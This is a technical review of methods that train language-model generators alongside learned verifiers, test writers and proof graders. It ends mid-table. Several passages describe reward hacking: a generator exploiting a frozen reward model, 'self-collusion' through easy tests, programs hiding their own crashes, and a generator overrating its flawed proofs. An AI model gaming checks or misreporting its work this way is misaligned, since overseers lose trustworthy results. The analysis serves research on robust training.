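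| | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 27.5 | 28.1 | 25.8 |
| Plain GRPO | 74.6 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 36.9 | 37.0 |
| Tango | 81.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 65.0 | 43.9 | 46.1 |

These are 7-billion-parameter models from 2025, far below today's level, so the comparison between the training methods matters more than the scores.

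The average makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because about 70% of its rise comes from 11 problems on three small tests. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, the rise from 10% to 20% means three more solved. The other eight are two from AIME 2024 and six from AMC 2023, which has 40 problems. The gains of about 7 points on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench are more convincing because those sets are much larger. Tango also raised the average from about 37 to about 47 with two other reinforcement learning algorithms, RLOO and REINFORCE++. On four tests outside mathematics, including reasoning about code and tables, the average rose from 57.6 to 61.1 with GRPO.

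On MATH-500, Tango needed 60 generator updates to match the accuracy that plain GRPO reached after 200. The saving in computation was proportionally smaller, because Tango also used 20 updates to train the verifier and another 40 to warm it up, which makes 120 in all. The verifier also has to write out a check of every solution.

Better ordinary training might also close much of the gap between plain GRPO and Tango. Rahman and colleagues trained the same base model with rewards for correct answers alone, and it averaged 45.2 on the same five sets, close to Tango's 46.1. Their result can't replace Tango's own baseline, because they used different problems and different solutions for the initial imitation.

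Zha and colleagues tested the verifier on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a verifier that rejects everything scores zero. Tango's verifier averaged 43.9. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat version of the model it started from, scored 32.6, and the best other model of similar size scored 42.1. Tango's verifier did comparatively well on the hardest problems but trailed that model by almost 18 points on grade-school ones. It had learned a good deal about judging steps from rewards for final verdicts alone, but it was still unreliable. The 14-billion-parameter verifier that Rahman and colleagues trained on synthetic step labels scored 67.5.

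### Freezing one partner at a time

To test whether both models need to learn, Zha and colleagues used a simpler task. The generator receives a list of words and joins their last letters, one word per step. A program can produce the correct output for every step, so the researchers could directly measure how accurately the checker judged the steps. The generator and the checker each had 1.5 billion parameters.

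- With both models learning, the generator reached its highest accuracy, and the verifier improved at judging both steps and whole solutions.
- With the generator frozen, the verifier improved at first and then levelled off, since it kept seeing the same kinds of solution.
- With the verifier frozen, the generator made no progress for the first 20 updates. It began to improve as α fell and the known answers took over, but it finished below a generator trained by plain GRPO with no verifier.

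Bad step rewards therefore did lasting harm even though their weight was small and shrinking. The frozen verifier was poor to begin with, since it had only a few dozen updates of supervised training, mainly to learn the format. The experiment included no accurate frozen verifier for comparison, so it doesn't show that a frozen verifier must do harm.

Rahman and colleagues tried something closer to that. They trained a 7-billion-parameter generator using the final verdicts of their own frozen 14-billion-parameter verifier as the only measure of correctness. The verifier's training labels came from a larger model that checked each solution 16 times, with a majority vote on each step. The generator averaged 48.9 on the same five mathematics sets, compared with 49.5 for Tango's longest run, which had 300 generator updates. The two projects differ in too many ways for these scores to rank the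 methods, but training a generator of this size with a good frozen verifier can evidently work well.

### PRIME: step scores from a second copy of the model

Tango's closest predecessor is PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. It too updates an evaluator throughout training with nothing more than known answers, but its evaluator writes no comments. PRIME starts with two copies of the same language model, keeps one fixed as a reference and trains the other. The reward for each token (a word or part of a word) is

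r = β · log(probability under the trained copy / probability under the reference copy)

where β is a constant. Training pushes the sum of these rewards up for right answers and down for wrong ones. The individual terms then serve as a score for each token, although no one has labelled the tokens. At the start the two copies are identical, so every reward is zero, and the evaluator learns entirely from the generator's current outputs.

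Cui and colleagues also tried an evaluator that had already trained on 500,000 additional examples. When they froze it, its accuracy started high and fell steadily as the generator changed. Zhou and colleagues could only infer this decline by comparing different generators, but Cui and colleagues observed it directly during a training run. Evaluators that kept learning became more accurate. The untrained copy of the generator's starting model was also a better starting point than the evaluator with the additional training, perhaps because the copy then learned only from this generator's answers.

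PRIME outperformed training on final answers alone, averaging 41.0 against 36.9 on seven mathematics and coding tests after 240 steps. When Zha and colleagues ran PRIME, it averaged 44.8 on their five mathematics sets, compared with 49.5 for Tango's longest run. Tango solved seven more problems than PRIME on AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 combined, which accounts for about 85% of that difference. On the two larger sets, Tango led by 2 points or less. Zha and colleagues attribute Tango's lead to a verifier that reasons in words and learns by reinforcement learning. They also argue that the verifier's rewards are harder to exploit because they vary from one check to the next. Tango differs from PRIME in all of these features, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

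### Cooper: updating a reward model that sees the answer

Tango takes most of the generator's reward from a fixed rule, while *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) takes all of it from a learned reward model. That model takes the problem, the known answer and the generator's solution as input, and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

The argument for a learned reward model is that rules for matching answers are too strict. Hong and colleagues tested Math-Verify, a common answer-matching program. Of the solutions it accepted, 96% were correct, but it accepted only 63% of correct solutions, often rejecting the others because their answers were in an unexpected form. On the same kind of test, the learned reward model was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 79.9% for Math-Verify.

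Cooper updates the generator with GRPO and then updates the reward model on pairs of solutions. It builds each pair as follows.

1. It picks at random one of the generator's solutions that Math-Verify accepts. This is the positive example.
2. An assistant model, which is a copy of the generator's starting model, rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer.
3. Math-Verify checks the rewritten version. If it accepts the answer, the assistant tries again. The version it rejects becomes the negative example.

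The reward model then learns to score the positive example above the negative one. The positive examples are reliable because Math-Verify rarely accepts a wrong answer. The negative examples depend more on the assistant working correctly, because about 28% of the solutions that Math-Verify rejected in the researchers' test were right.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

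| Source of the generator's reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Math-Verify | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

For Qwen, the paper lists the frozen model's average as 38.91 and the starting average as 54.93, but the individual scores average 29.2 and 54.6.

With the frozen reward model, both generators ended up far worse than they had started. In the Qwen run, accuracy on MATH-500 began to collapse around step 120, while the reward jumped to nearly 1.0. The generator had learned to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly whether or not they were right, even though the reward model was given the correct answer as input. Under Cooper, the average reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

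The updates barely changed the reward model's accuracy on a fixed test, which stayed at around 89.7%. Such a test therefore could not have distinguished a reward model that the generator was about to exploit from one that could resist exploitation. As Gupta and Joshi concluded, the error rate alone is a poor guide. It is less clear why Cooper's updates worked, since the negative examples came from the assistant rather than the generator's own exploits. Those examples may have forced the reward model to keep using the final answer.

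Cooper prevented a severe failure but gained only about half a point over Math-Verify, which needs less compute and no training. Its advantage could be larger on tasks where fixed rules miss more correct answers. But Cooper still needs a rule that is reliable when it accepts an answer, so it doesn't extend directly to tasks without one.

### Training only the judge

In Tango, the verifier and generator have separate weights, so the verifier can help the generator only through its rewards. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (February 2026) measures how much practice at judging can directly improve solving, by rewarding a single model only for judging its own solutions. Each of its training batches held equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, which also guards against the collapse that occurred in Tango.

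The table compares average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks across three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Rewarded for | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Judging only | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Both in every update | 21.1 | 28.5 | 37.2 |
| Solving and judging in alternation | 22.7 | 29.4 | 40.3 |

Models trained only as judges also reasoned more briefly than models trained only as solvers. The 7-billion-parameter judge used about a quarter as many tokens. Training at solving helped less with judging. The smallest model's ability to judge another model's solutions stayed almost the same, the 3-billion-parameter model got worse at it, and the largest model improved.

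The researchers suggest that a model trained as a judge detects errors in its own reasoning sooner. To test this, they gave models partial solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted mistakes and asked them to continue. The model trained as a judge reached the right answer more often than the one trained as a solver.

Some losses don't show in the averages. On AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter judge scored 11.7% and the solver scored 18.1%. Alternating the two kinds of training avoided most of that loss, and at every model size it worked better than combining them in each update. These results favour training in turns, as Tango does, but the gains over training on solving alone were only 0.9 to 2.5 points, and the experiments covered only small models and mathematics.

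## CURE and Code-A1: a programmer and a test writer

Tango's verifier reads a solution and gives its own verdict. When the solution is a program, the evaluator can instead write unit tests, and a computer runs the program to see whether it passes. A unit test is an input paired with the output a correct program should return, such as [3, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 3] for a sorting program. The evaluator can still make mistakes, either by getting the expected output wrong, so that correct programs fail, or by choosing an input so easy that incorrect programs pass.

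### A table of programs and tests

In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write both programs and tests, using a method they call CURE. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. CURE runs every program on all 16 tests and on the ground-truth tests that come with the problem. A program's reward is the number of ground-truth tests it passes, and CURE treats it as correct if it passes all of them.

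After CURE identifies the correct programs, it can score the model's own tests. In this smaller example, programs A and B are correct and C and D are wrong.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| B (correct) | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| C (wrong) | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| D (wrong) | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Reward for the test | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

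The reward for a test is

R = c · w − s

where w is the number of wrong programs, s is the number of wrong programs that pass the test, and c is 1 if every correct program passes it and 0 otherwise. A test that all the correct programs pass therefore earns a point for each wrong program that fails it. A test that any correct program fails loses a point for each wrong program that passes it. (The formula as printed multiplies over all the programs, which would make c zero whenever one of them is wrong, but the paper's explanation shows that it means only the correct ones.)

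The average reward in the example is 0, so GRPO reinforces test 1, discourages test 3 and leaves the other two alone. A simpler rule, which gives a test 1 point if every correct program passes it, would reward tests 1 and 2 equally. The model could then earn the maximum reward by writing only easy tests.

### When generated tests can be trusted

CURE's reward comes from an analysis of how well generated tests pick out correct programs. A common way to use such tests is to write many programs and keep the one that passes the most. The paper defines reward precision as the probability that a correct program passes more of the generated tests than a wrong one. As the number of tests grows, this probability approaches 1 if and only if μ is positive, where

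μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00

- p_u is the probability that a generated test is correct.
- p_01 is the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test.
- p_00 is the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test.

The analysis assumes that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. The first term is then the chance that a test puts the correct program ahead, and the second is the chance that it puts the wrong program ahead. Their difference, μ, is the correct program's expected lead per test.

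μ is Youden's index J in another form. A single test accepts a correct program with probability p_u and a wrong one with probability p_u · p_01 + (1 − p_u)p_00, and μ is the first probability minus the second. The same quantity therefore determines both whether GRPO learns in the right direction and whether a large set of tests ranks programs correctly.

The formula implies that μ can be positive even when most of the tests are wrong, as long as wrong programs rarely pass the wrong tests. In one of the paper's experiments, CURE ended with p_01 at 36.5% and p_00 at 9.1%, so μ is positive if more than about one test in eight is correct. With the simpler reward, the rates were 42.2% and 14.7%, and more than about one test in five would have to be correct.

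The theory gives less assurance when there are few tests. It guarantees a reward precision of at least 1 − e^(−μ²m/8) for m tests, which is only 39% when μ is 0.5 and m is 16. It also assumes that tests err independently. A model that misreads a problem may write a wrong program and several wrong tests that all agree with it, and more tests of that kind don't help. For this reason, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* that agreement between programs and tests can preserve a shared misunderstanding.

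### What CURE improved

The researchers trained two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models on 4,500 competition problems. The table averages their results over five sets of programming problems. "Best of 16" means the model wrote 16 programs and 16 tests, then used the tests to choose one program.

| | Correct tests | Correct programs | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 27.3 | 30.2 | 36.5 |
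| 7B, after CURE | 60.0 | 34.5 | 45.8 |
| 14B, before training | 40.2 | 35.8 | 45.2 |
| 14B, after CURE | 82.9 | 42.1 | 53.8 |

The tests improved far more than the programs. This fits CURE's design, in which the generated tests never affect a program's reward during training. They can help the programmer only through the shared weights, or later, when the model uses them to choose among finished programs.

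In *CoSPlay*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the CURE models again on four of the five sets and found the same pattern. To check how useful the tests were, they used each model's tests to choose among programs from the same 7B model. For the 14B model, CURE raised the share of correct tests from 32.4% to 82.4%, but the share of problems on which the tests picked out a correct program rose only from 29.1% to 33.6%. Many of the additional correct tests evidently did little to separate good programs from bad ones. Hu and colleagues also found that this model's tests used relatively few different inputs.

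CURE needs no reference programs, which are expensive to collect, but it does need ground-truth tests. Liang and colleagues use it as an example of training that has no reference code but still relies on reference supervision. The tests determine which programs count as correct, and therefore determine every reward.

The trained test writer can partly replace ground-truth tests as the source of reward. The researchers froze a 4-billion-parameter model trained with CURE and used its tests as the only reward for a 14-billion-parameter programmer. After 150 steps, the programmer had improved about as much as one trained with ground-truth tests. However, the test writer had itself learned from ground-truth tests, and the run was short.

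### The same table without training

Hu and colleagues' own method, CoSPlay, uses the table of programs and tests only while answering a problem, without ground-truth tests or any change to the model's weights. It starts with 16 programs and 16 tests, and keeps a test only if at least three of four attempts to work out its expected output agree. It repeats these steps for up to five rounds.

1. Replace programs that fail every test.
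2. Rewrite the test that the fewest programs pass, leaving aside tests that none pass, since a wrong program and a wrong test may share the same mistake.
3. Find the test that most programs, but not all, pass, and ask the model to repair the programs that fail it.
4. Replace tests that every program passes or every program fails.

If several programs tie at the end, CoSPlay runs them on new inputs and picks one from the largest group whose outputs agree. With the untrained 7B model, CoSPlay raised best-of-16 accuracy from 22.1% to 33.2%. The CURE-trained model reached 32.9% when choosing from its own 16 programs, and combining it with CoSPlay gave 38.6%.

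CURE's gain in selection can therefore be achieved without training. However, CoSPlay repeats its extra computation for every problem and leaves the model unchanged. The CoSPlay paper also predicts that the method will fail when the model is too weak for the task, because passing more tests then no longer indicates correctness.

### Self-collusion

CURE's test writer sees only the problem, so it cannot aim a test at a particular program's mistake. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a test writer that can also read the program. In one example, the program should list every distinct set of three input numbers that add up to a target. It passed all of the dataset's tests but sometimes listed the same set more than once. After training, the test writer produced the input [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] with a target of 0, which exposes the bug because the program can build −2, 1, 1 from different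 copies of the number 1.

The researchers argue that a single model shouldn't have this access to its own programs, because a model that earns both rewards can gain more when its programs pass than it loses by writing weak tests. They call this self-collusion.

Suppose a program's reward is the share of tests it passes. Half the reward for a set of tests is for validity, and the other half is for the share of those tests that the program fails.

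| | Program's reward | Tests' reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid tests that the program always passes | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Valid tests that the program fails half the time | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

A model that receives the total reward scores higher with easy tests, while a separate test writer, which receives only the reward in the second column, scores higher with hard ones. Earlier single-model systems, such as CURE, avoid the incentive to write easy tests by hiding the programs from the model when it writes tests, but this makes the tests more generic.

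### Two models with opposed rewards

Code-A1 trains two models that start from the same weights. One writes programs and the other writes tests, after some supervised practice at the test format. In each round:

1. The programmer writes eight programs for a problem.
2. For each program, the test writer reads the problem and the program and writes eight sets of five tests.
3. A computer runs each test's input on a reference solution. It discards inputs that cause an error or repeat an earlier test. If the test writer predicted the wrong output, the computer substitutes the correct one and still uses the test, but the test counts as invalid in the test writer's reward.
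4. The computer runs each program on the remaining tests and on a stored list of tests that earlier programs failed, which the paper calls the Mistake Book.
5. Both models update with GRPO.

Let N be the share of new tests that the program passes, H the share of stored tests it passes, and V the share of new tests that are valid. Once the Mistake Book has entries for a problem, the rewards are

programmer: (H + N)/2

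test writer: α · V + (1 − α) · (H − N + 1)/2

with α set to 0.5. If a program passes 60% of the stored tests and 40% of the new ones, and four of the five new tests are valid, the programmer earns 0.5 and the test writer earns 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Without stored tests, the programmer earns N and the difficulty term for the test writer is 1 − N.

The comparison with stored tests halves the pressure on the test writer to write harder tests, although the paper presents it as a way to increase that pressure. The competing sets of tests for one program all share the same H, so H cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average, leaving only a smaller weight on N.

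The Mistake Book matters more for the programmer. It stores each test that a program fails and removes the test once later programs have passed it often enough. The programmer therefore can't earn full reward by passing the latest tests while repeating old bugs.

### Small gains over fixed tests

The researchers compared Code-A1 with two other methods: training on fixed tests, and self-play, in which one model wrote both the programs and the tests but couldn't see the programs when writing tests. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of programming problems.

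| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| Fixed tests | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| Self-play | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
| Code-A1 | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 scored highest at every size, but it led fixed tests by only 0.4 to 1.0 points and self-play by 0.3 to 1.5. The paper calls the fixed tests human-written, but the training problems come from KodCode, which its creators describe as a synthetic dataset. The comparison therefore may not show how Code-A1 would do against tests that people wrote.

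The researchers score test writing by multiplying the percentage of correct tests by the percentage of planted bugs that the tests catch. Code-A1 scored 15.29 at 3B and 19.74 at 7B, and self-play scored 15.09 and 19.52. Both methods scored well above the untrained models, which scored 8.91 and 14.72.

The paper also reports that its 7B programmer outscored CURE's 14B model, 70.72 to 68.05. This is weak evidence about which method is better, because Code-A1 started from models specialised in programming. Its 7B model scored 68.35 before any reinforcement learning, which is higher than CURE's 14B model scored after it.

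### What separate weights contribute

The paper claims that separating the models removes the risk of collusion. Its experiments with the 1.5B model allow a partial test.

| | Programming | Test writing |
|---|---|---|
| One model, programs hidden | 55.88 | 6.76 |
| Two models, programs hidden | 55.00 | 5.59 |
| Two models, programs visible (Code-A1) | 56.95 | 7.14 |
| Code-A1 without the Mistake Book | 55.78 | 6.99 |
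| Code-A1 without predicting outputs | 56.59 | 2.43 |

When the test writer couldn't see the programs, two models did slightly worse than one at both tasks. Letting it see them added almost 2 points in programming, so the advantage seems to come from seeing the programs rather than from having separate weights.

Separation could still be necessary to make that access safe, but the paper doesn't report the experiment needed to show this, in which a single model would see its own programs. Self-collusion is a plausible prediction, but the researchers didn't observe it.

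The prediction also depends on how training assigns credit. In the example above, the single model favors easy tests because it earns the sum of the two rewards. CURE compares tests only with other tests, so a test gets no credit when a program does well. Even if a single model trained this way could see its programs, its test-writing role would still earn more for hard tests. Habits from one role might carry over to the other through the shared weights, as *Soft-SVeRL* warned, but that is a less direct route to easy tests than the one Code-A1 describes.

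Separate weights do not prevent easy tests on their own, because the reward determines which tests the model writes. When the researchers set α to 1, so that only validity counted, the separate test writer settled on trivial tests. When they set α to 0, so that only difficulty counted, training became unstable and the test-writing score fell to 3.94.

Studies of other loops disagree about whether to share weights. *Tool-R0* (2026) trains one model to invent tasks that require software tools and another to solve them. Giving both roles the same weights lowered the score by 17.42 points, to 30.42. The paper attributes the drop to conflicting updates, in which training for one role undoes what the other has learned, and doesn't mention collusion. *STRETCH the Boundaries* (2026) found that in a loop for operations research and negotiation tasks, one shared adapter (a small set of added weights)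 worked better than a separate adapter for each role.

### Opposed rewards need a source of truth

Opposed rewards, which also appear in loops for mathematics and open-ended writing, work in Code-A1 because of the reference solution. If a test's expected output is right, a program that fails the test has a bug, so rewarding the test writer for failures rewards it for finding real bugs. Without the reference solution, the test writer could most easily make programs fail by writing wrong expected outputs. CURE discourages wrong expected outputs by penalising tests that correct programs fail, so its two roles don't need to be opponents.

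The researchers never removed the reference solution, so they didn't measure how much it contributes. Another of their experiments suggests that it matters more than training the two models against each other. They trained new 1.5B programmers on fixed sets of generated tests. With tests from the trained Code-A1 test writer, the programmer scored 56.75, only 0.2 points below the full system. With tests from the untrained test writer, it scored 55.40, still about 4 points above the starting score. The reference solution probably supplied the expected outputs for these tests, since the untrained test writer usually got them wrong on a separate benchmark.

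In *ZeroCoder*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to do without ground truth of either kind. One model writes both programs and tests, and a fixed statistical rule uses the table to select a group of programs that appear correct. Those programs earn a reward of 1. A test earns a reward if one of the selected programs passes it, and a further reward for each "mutant" it catches. A mutant is a copy of that program with a small deliberate fault.

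The table shows average programming accuracy for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7 |
| Fixed tests from the original model | 31.1 |
| New tests each round, with no training in writing tests | 32.9 |
| ZeroCoder, depending on the selection rule | 35.1–39.8 |
| ZeroCoder with ten labelled problems | 42.2 |
| The same, without the reward for catching mutants | 35.3 |

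The programmer got worse when trained against poor tests but improved when both roles were trained. The mutant reward accounted for most of the gain in the version with labelled problems. As in CURE and Code-A1, the test writer needs a reward for tests that distinguish good programs from bad ones.

In some runs, the selection rules became less reliable, and the share of selected programs that failed the official tests fluctuated and sometimes rose. This happened because each rule makes fixed assumptions about how reliable the programs and tests are. Fan and colleagues call this selector drift. They reduced it by using ten problems with known solutions and tests to readjust the rule before every step, and came close to the results of training with full ground truth. Running code can replace much of the ground truth in this setting, but a small amount of ground truth still helped considerably.

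### ACE: tests that try to crash a program

A test writer doesn't have to predict outputs. In *ACE*, Huang, Yu and Wei (2026) train a model to write only inputs, and count a program as failing if it crashes or doesn't finish in time. They argue that once a programmer is reasonably good, tests with known outputs mostly confirm what it can already do. Inputs alone can cover cases where the model couldn't work out the right answer, such as very large inputs or unusual combinations of values.

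ACE labels an input good if some programs crash on it and others don't, and bad if none crash. If every program crashes, ACE discards the input, since it may break the problem's rules. The test writer learns from these labels through Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which resembles DPO but doesn't need paired examples. The two roles share a base model but have separate adapters.

Testing only for crashes can't detect wrong answers. A sorting program that returns its input unchanged would survive every such test. ACE therefore also runs the programs on ground-truth tests. It keeps a program for training only if it passes at least 80% of those tests and survives at least 30% of the generated inputs. It then chooses at most two of the 16 programs for each problem. The paper describes its supervision as coming solely from execution, but the choice of which programs the model imitates still depends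 on correct outputs that neither role produced.

After five rounds, Qwen3-4B improved from 41.7% to 46.7% on a set of competition problems. The evidence about what caused this is hard to interpret, because full ACE scores only 34.8% on the same benchmark in the experiments that remove one component at a time. That is below the untrained model's 41.7% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. In the same experiments, replacing the trained test writer with one that wrote random tests lowered the score to 30.7%.

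Execution-based rewards also allow reward hacking. A program can catch its own errors and carry on, which hides a failure without fixing it. Huang and colleagues raise this as a risk but don't measure how often it happens. The ground-truth tests limit such hacking only on the inputs they cover, and ACE's generated inputs are meant to go beyond those.

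## DeepSeekMath-V2: a proof writer, a proof checker and a check on the checker

A proof written in ordinary language can't be tested by running it, as a program can. It needs a reader who can follow the argument, although software can check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. Comparing final answers, which gave Tango most of its reward, isn't enough, because many proof problems have no final answer and bad reasoning can still reach a correct one. For example, cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid step.

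In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained one model to write proofs and another to grade them. They had found that models trained to get final answers right often accept wrong proofs, even ones with obvious flaws, so they trained the grader first.

### Learning to grade

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An existing DeepSeek model wrote the proofs, revising each one several times because its first attempts tended to be short and full of errors. Mathematical experts then graded a random sample on a three-level scale:

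- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then lists the flaws it finds and grades the proof. If the expert's grade is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, provided it follows the required format. For example, grading a flawless proof 0.5 instead of 1 earns half the full reward.

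This rule rewards a correct grade even when the verifier misidentifies the error. If a proof deserves 0 because it skips a case, a verifier that grades it 0 but objects to a valid inequality still earns the full reward, as Tango's verifier could when it misjudged individual steps. Such comments would also mislead a generator that tries to repair the proof.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reject a bad proof for the wrong reasons. Experts analysed 888 model-written proofs in university-level mathematics, and 11 models then checked the same proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% with an analysis that matched the experts'. Across all the models, requiring a sound analysis lowered the share of invalid proofs caught by an average of 12.3 percentage points.

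### A check on the checker

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier, which grades the verifier's analysis. Experts first scored a set of analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported flaws were real and justified the grade. The meta-verifier learned by reinforcement learning to match those scores. The researchers then continued training the verifier with a new reward:

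R = R_format · R_score · R_meta

R_format is 1 or 0, R_score is the earlier reward for matching the expert's grade, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's score. Because the terms multiply, a response that gives the right grade but invents a flaw earns 1 × 0 = 0. If the reward were the average of the two scores, the same response would earn 0.5.

The meta-judge in Meta-Rewarding also judged judgments, but it had no outside labels, whereas this meta-verifier learned from expert scores. The meta-verifier's task is also easier than the verifier's, since it only has to confirm or dismiss flaws the verifier has already reported. Rahman and colleagues used a related step to make training data for their verifier. A model criticised each verification, and a second prompt had a model use the criticism to write a corrected version.

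Kong and colleagues partly tested this idea. They trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier in two ways. One rewarded only its verdict, and the other also rewarded the quality of its analysis. Rewarding the analysis as well raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 67.3% to 72.1%, while the share of valid proofs accepted stayed at about 66%. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is only a few proofs. Their meta-verifier also had an advantage over DeepSeek's, because it could compare each analysis with an expert's.

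The choice of training examples mattered more. When Kong and colleagues added harder cases, most of which were flawed, the verifier became too strict and accepted only 56.8% of valid proofs. They then added about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired using experts' corrections, and acceptance rose to 81.4%. Tango's verifier became even stricter and learned to reject everything.

### Paying the generator to admit failure

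At first, the generator's reward was simply the verifier's grade. But when Shao and colleagues asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

Here s is the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ is the generator's own grade, and m is the score that the verifier, acting as meta-verifier, gives the self-assessment. A response in the wrong format receives zero reward. The table assumes that m is 1.

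| Verifier's grade | Generator's own grade | For the proof | For the self-assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1 |

A failed proof earns a reward of 0.24 if the generator correctly rates it as failed, and nothing if the generator rates it as correct. A correct proof earns 0.76 even if the generator wrongly rates it as failed, so accurate self-assessment can't make up for a bad proof. A generator that finds a flaw in its draft earns the most by fixing it before answering.

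The reward gives the generator no incentive to report its uncertainty. Suppose the generator estimates that the verifier will grade its proof 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The expected reward for the self-assessment is then 0.24p for a self-grade of 1, 0.24(1 − p) for a 0, and 0.12 for a 0.5. Since 0.5 never beats the better of the other two, the best policy is to self-grade 1 whenever p is above one half.

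Every part of this reward also depends on the verifier. If the verifier accepts a wrong proof and the generator calls it correct, the generator can earn the full reward of 1. So the generator learns to predict the verifier's grade, which is the same as assessing its own proof honestly only when that grade is right.

### Passing skills between the two models

Training proceeds in rounds and uses GRPO for both models. In each round the verifier trains first. The generator then starts from the verifier's weights, so it can already check proofs before it trains to write better ones. Rejection fine-tuning then combines both skills in one model by sampling many outputs, keeping the good ones and training the model to imitate them. The next round's verifier starts from that combined model.

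Passing weights back to the verifier makes sense if learning to write proofs helps a model check them. Kong and colleagues compared 11 models on 31 doctoral-level problems and found that better proof writers rejected more of the invalid proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation between proof writing and overall checking ability was only 0.21, partly because some strong writers also rejected many valid proofs. The study compared different models, so it doesn't show what happens when one model trains on both tasks.

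### Replacing human labels with repeated checks

As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler, and the verifier needs new graded proofs to learn from. Experts supplied these at first, with several of the verifier's analyses to help them find flaws. Shao and colleagues then automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the system runs several meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
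3. The system looks at the analyses that gave the lowest grade. If enough of them are valid, the proof receives that grade.
4. If no analysis found a confirmed flaw, the proof receives a 1. The system discards any remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

Suppose the verifier writes 16 analyses of a proof, of which 13 find no flaw and three grade it 0. Voting is used only to decide whether a reported flaw is real. Meta-verification confirms two of the three analyses, which is the number the rule requires, so the proof is labelled 0. A majority vote on the grade would have labelled it 1.

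Repeated checks can make these labels more accurate than the verifier's single verdicts. If one analysis has a 20% chance of catching a certain flaw, eight independent analyses have an 83% chance. False alarms also accumulate. If each analysis has a 5% chance of inventing a flaw in a sound proof, the proof has less than a 4% chance of getting through 64 analyses without one. Meta-verification is meant to remove these false alarms. If the verifier never notices a flaw, neither step helps, and the next verifier trains on a proof wrongly labeled 1.

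In the last two rounds, the automatic procedure replaced human labelling entirely, though the experts' earlier grades still shaped the verifier and the meta-verifier. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks, but they give no figures.

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a method that rejects a proof if even one of several checks finds a flaw. Its accuracy rose steadily as they added checks, while that of majority voting hardly changed. A more efficient version first checks the whole proof, then focuses on each half and each quarter, and stops when it finds a flaw. On 1,000 olympiad solutions with human grades, this version raised the share of flawed solutions that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct solutions it accepted from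 92% to 85%.

Some of that fall came from mistakes in the human grades. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-5 had rejected a supposedly correct solution. In nine, GPT-5 had found a critical error that the human graders missed. In another nine it objected to something minor, and in two its objection was nonsense. Of 20 objections from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 were nonsense. Rejecting a proof on a single objection therefore works best with a verifier whose objections are usually valid.

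### Who graded the results

Experts graded only some of the results in the *DeepSeekMath-V2* paper.

| Result | Graded by |
|---|---|
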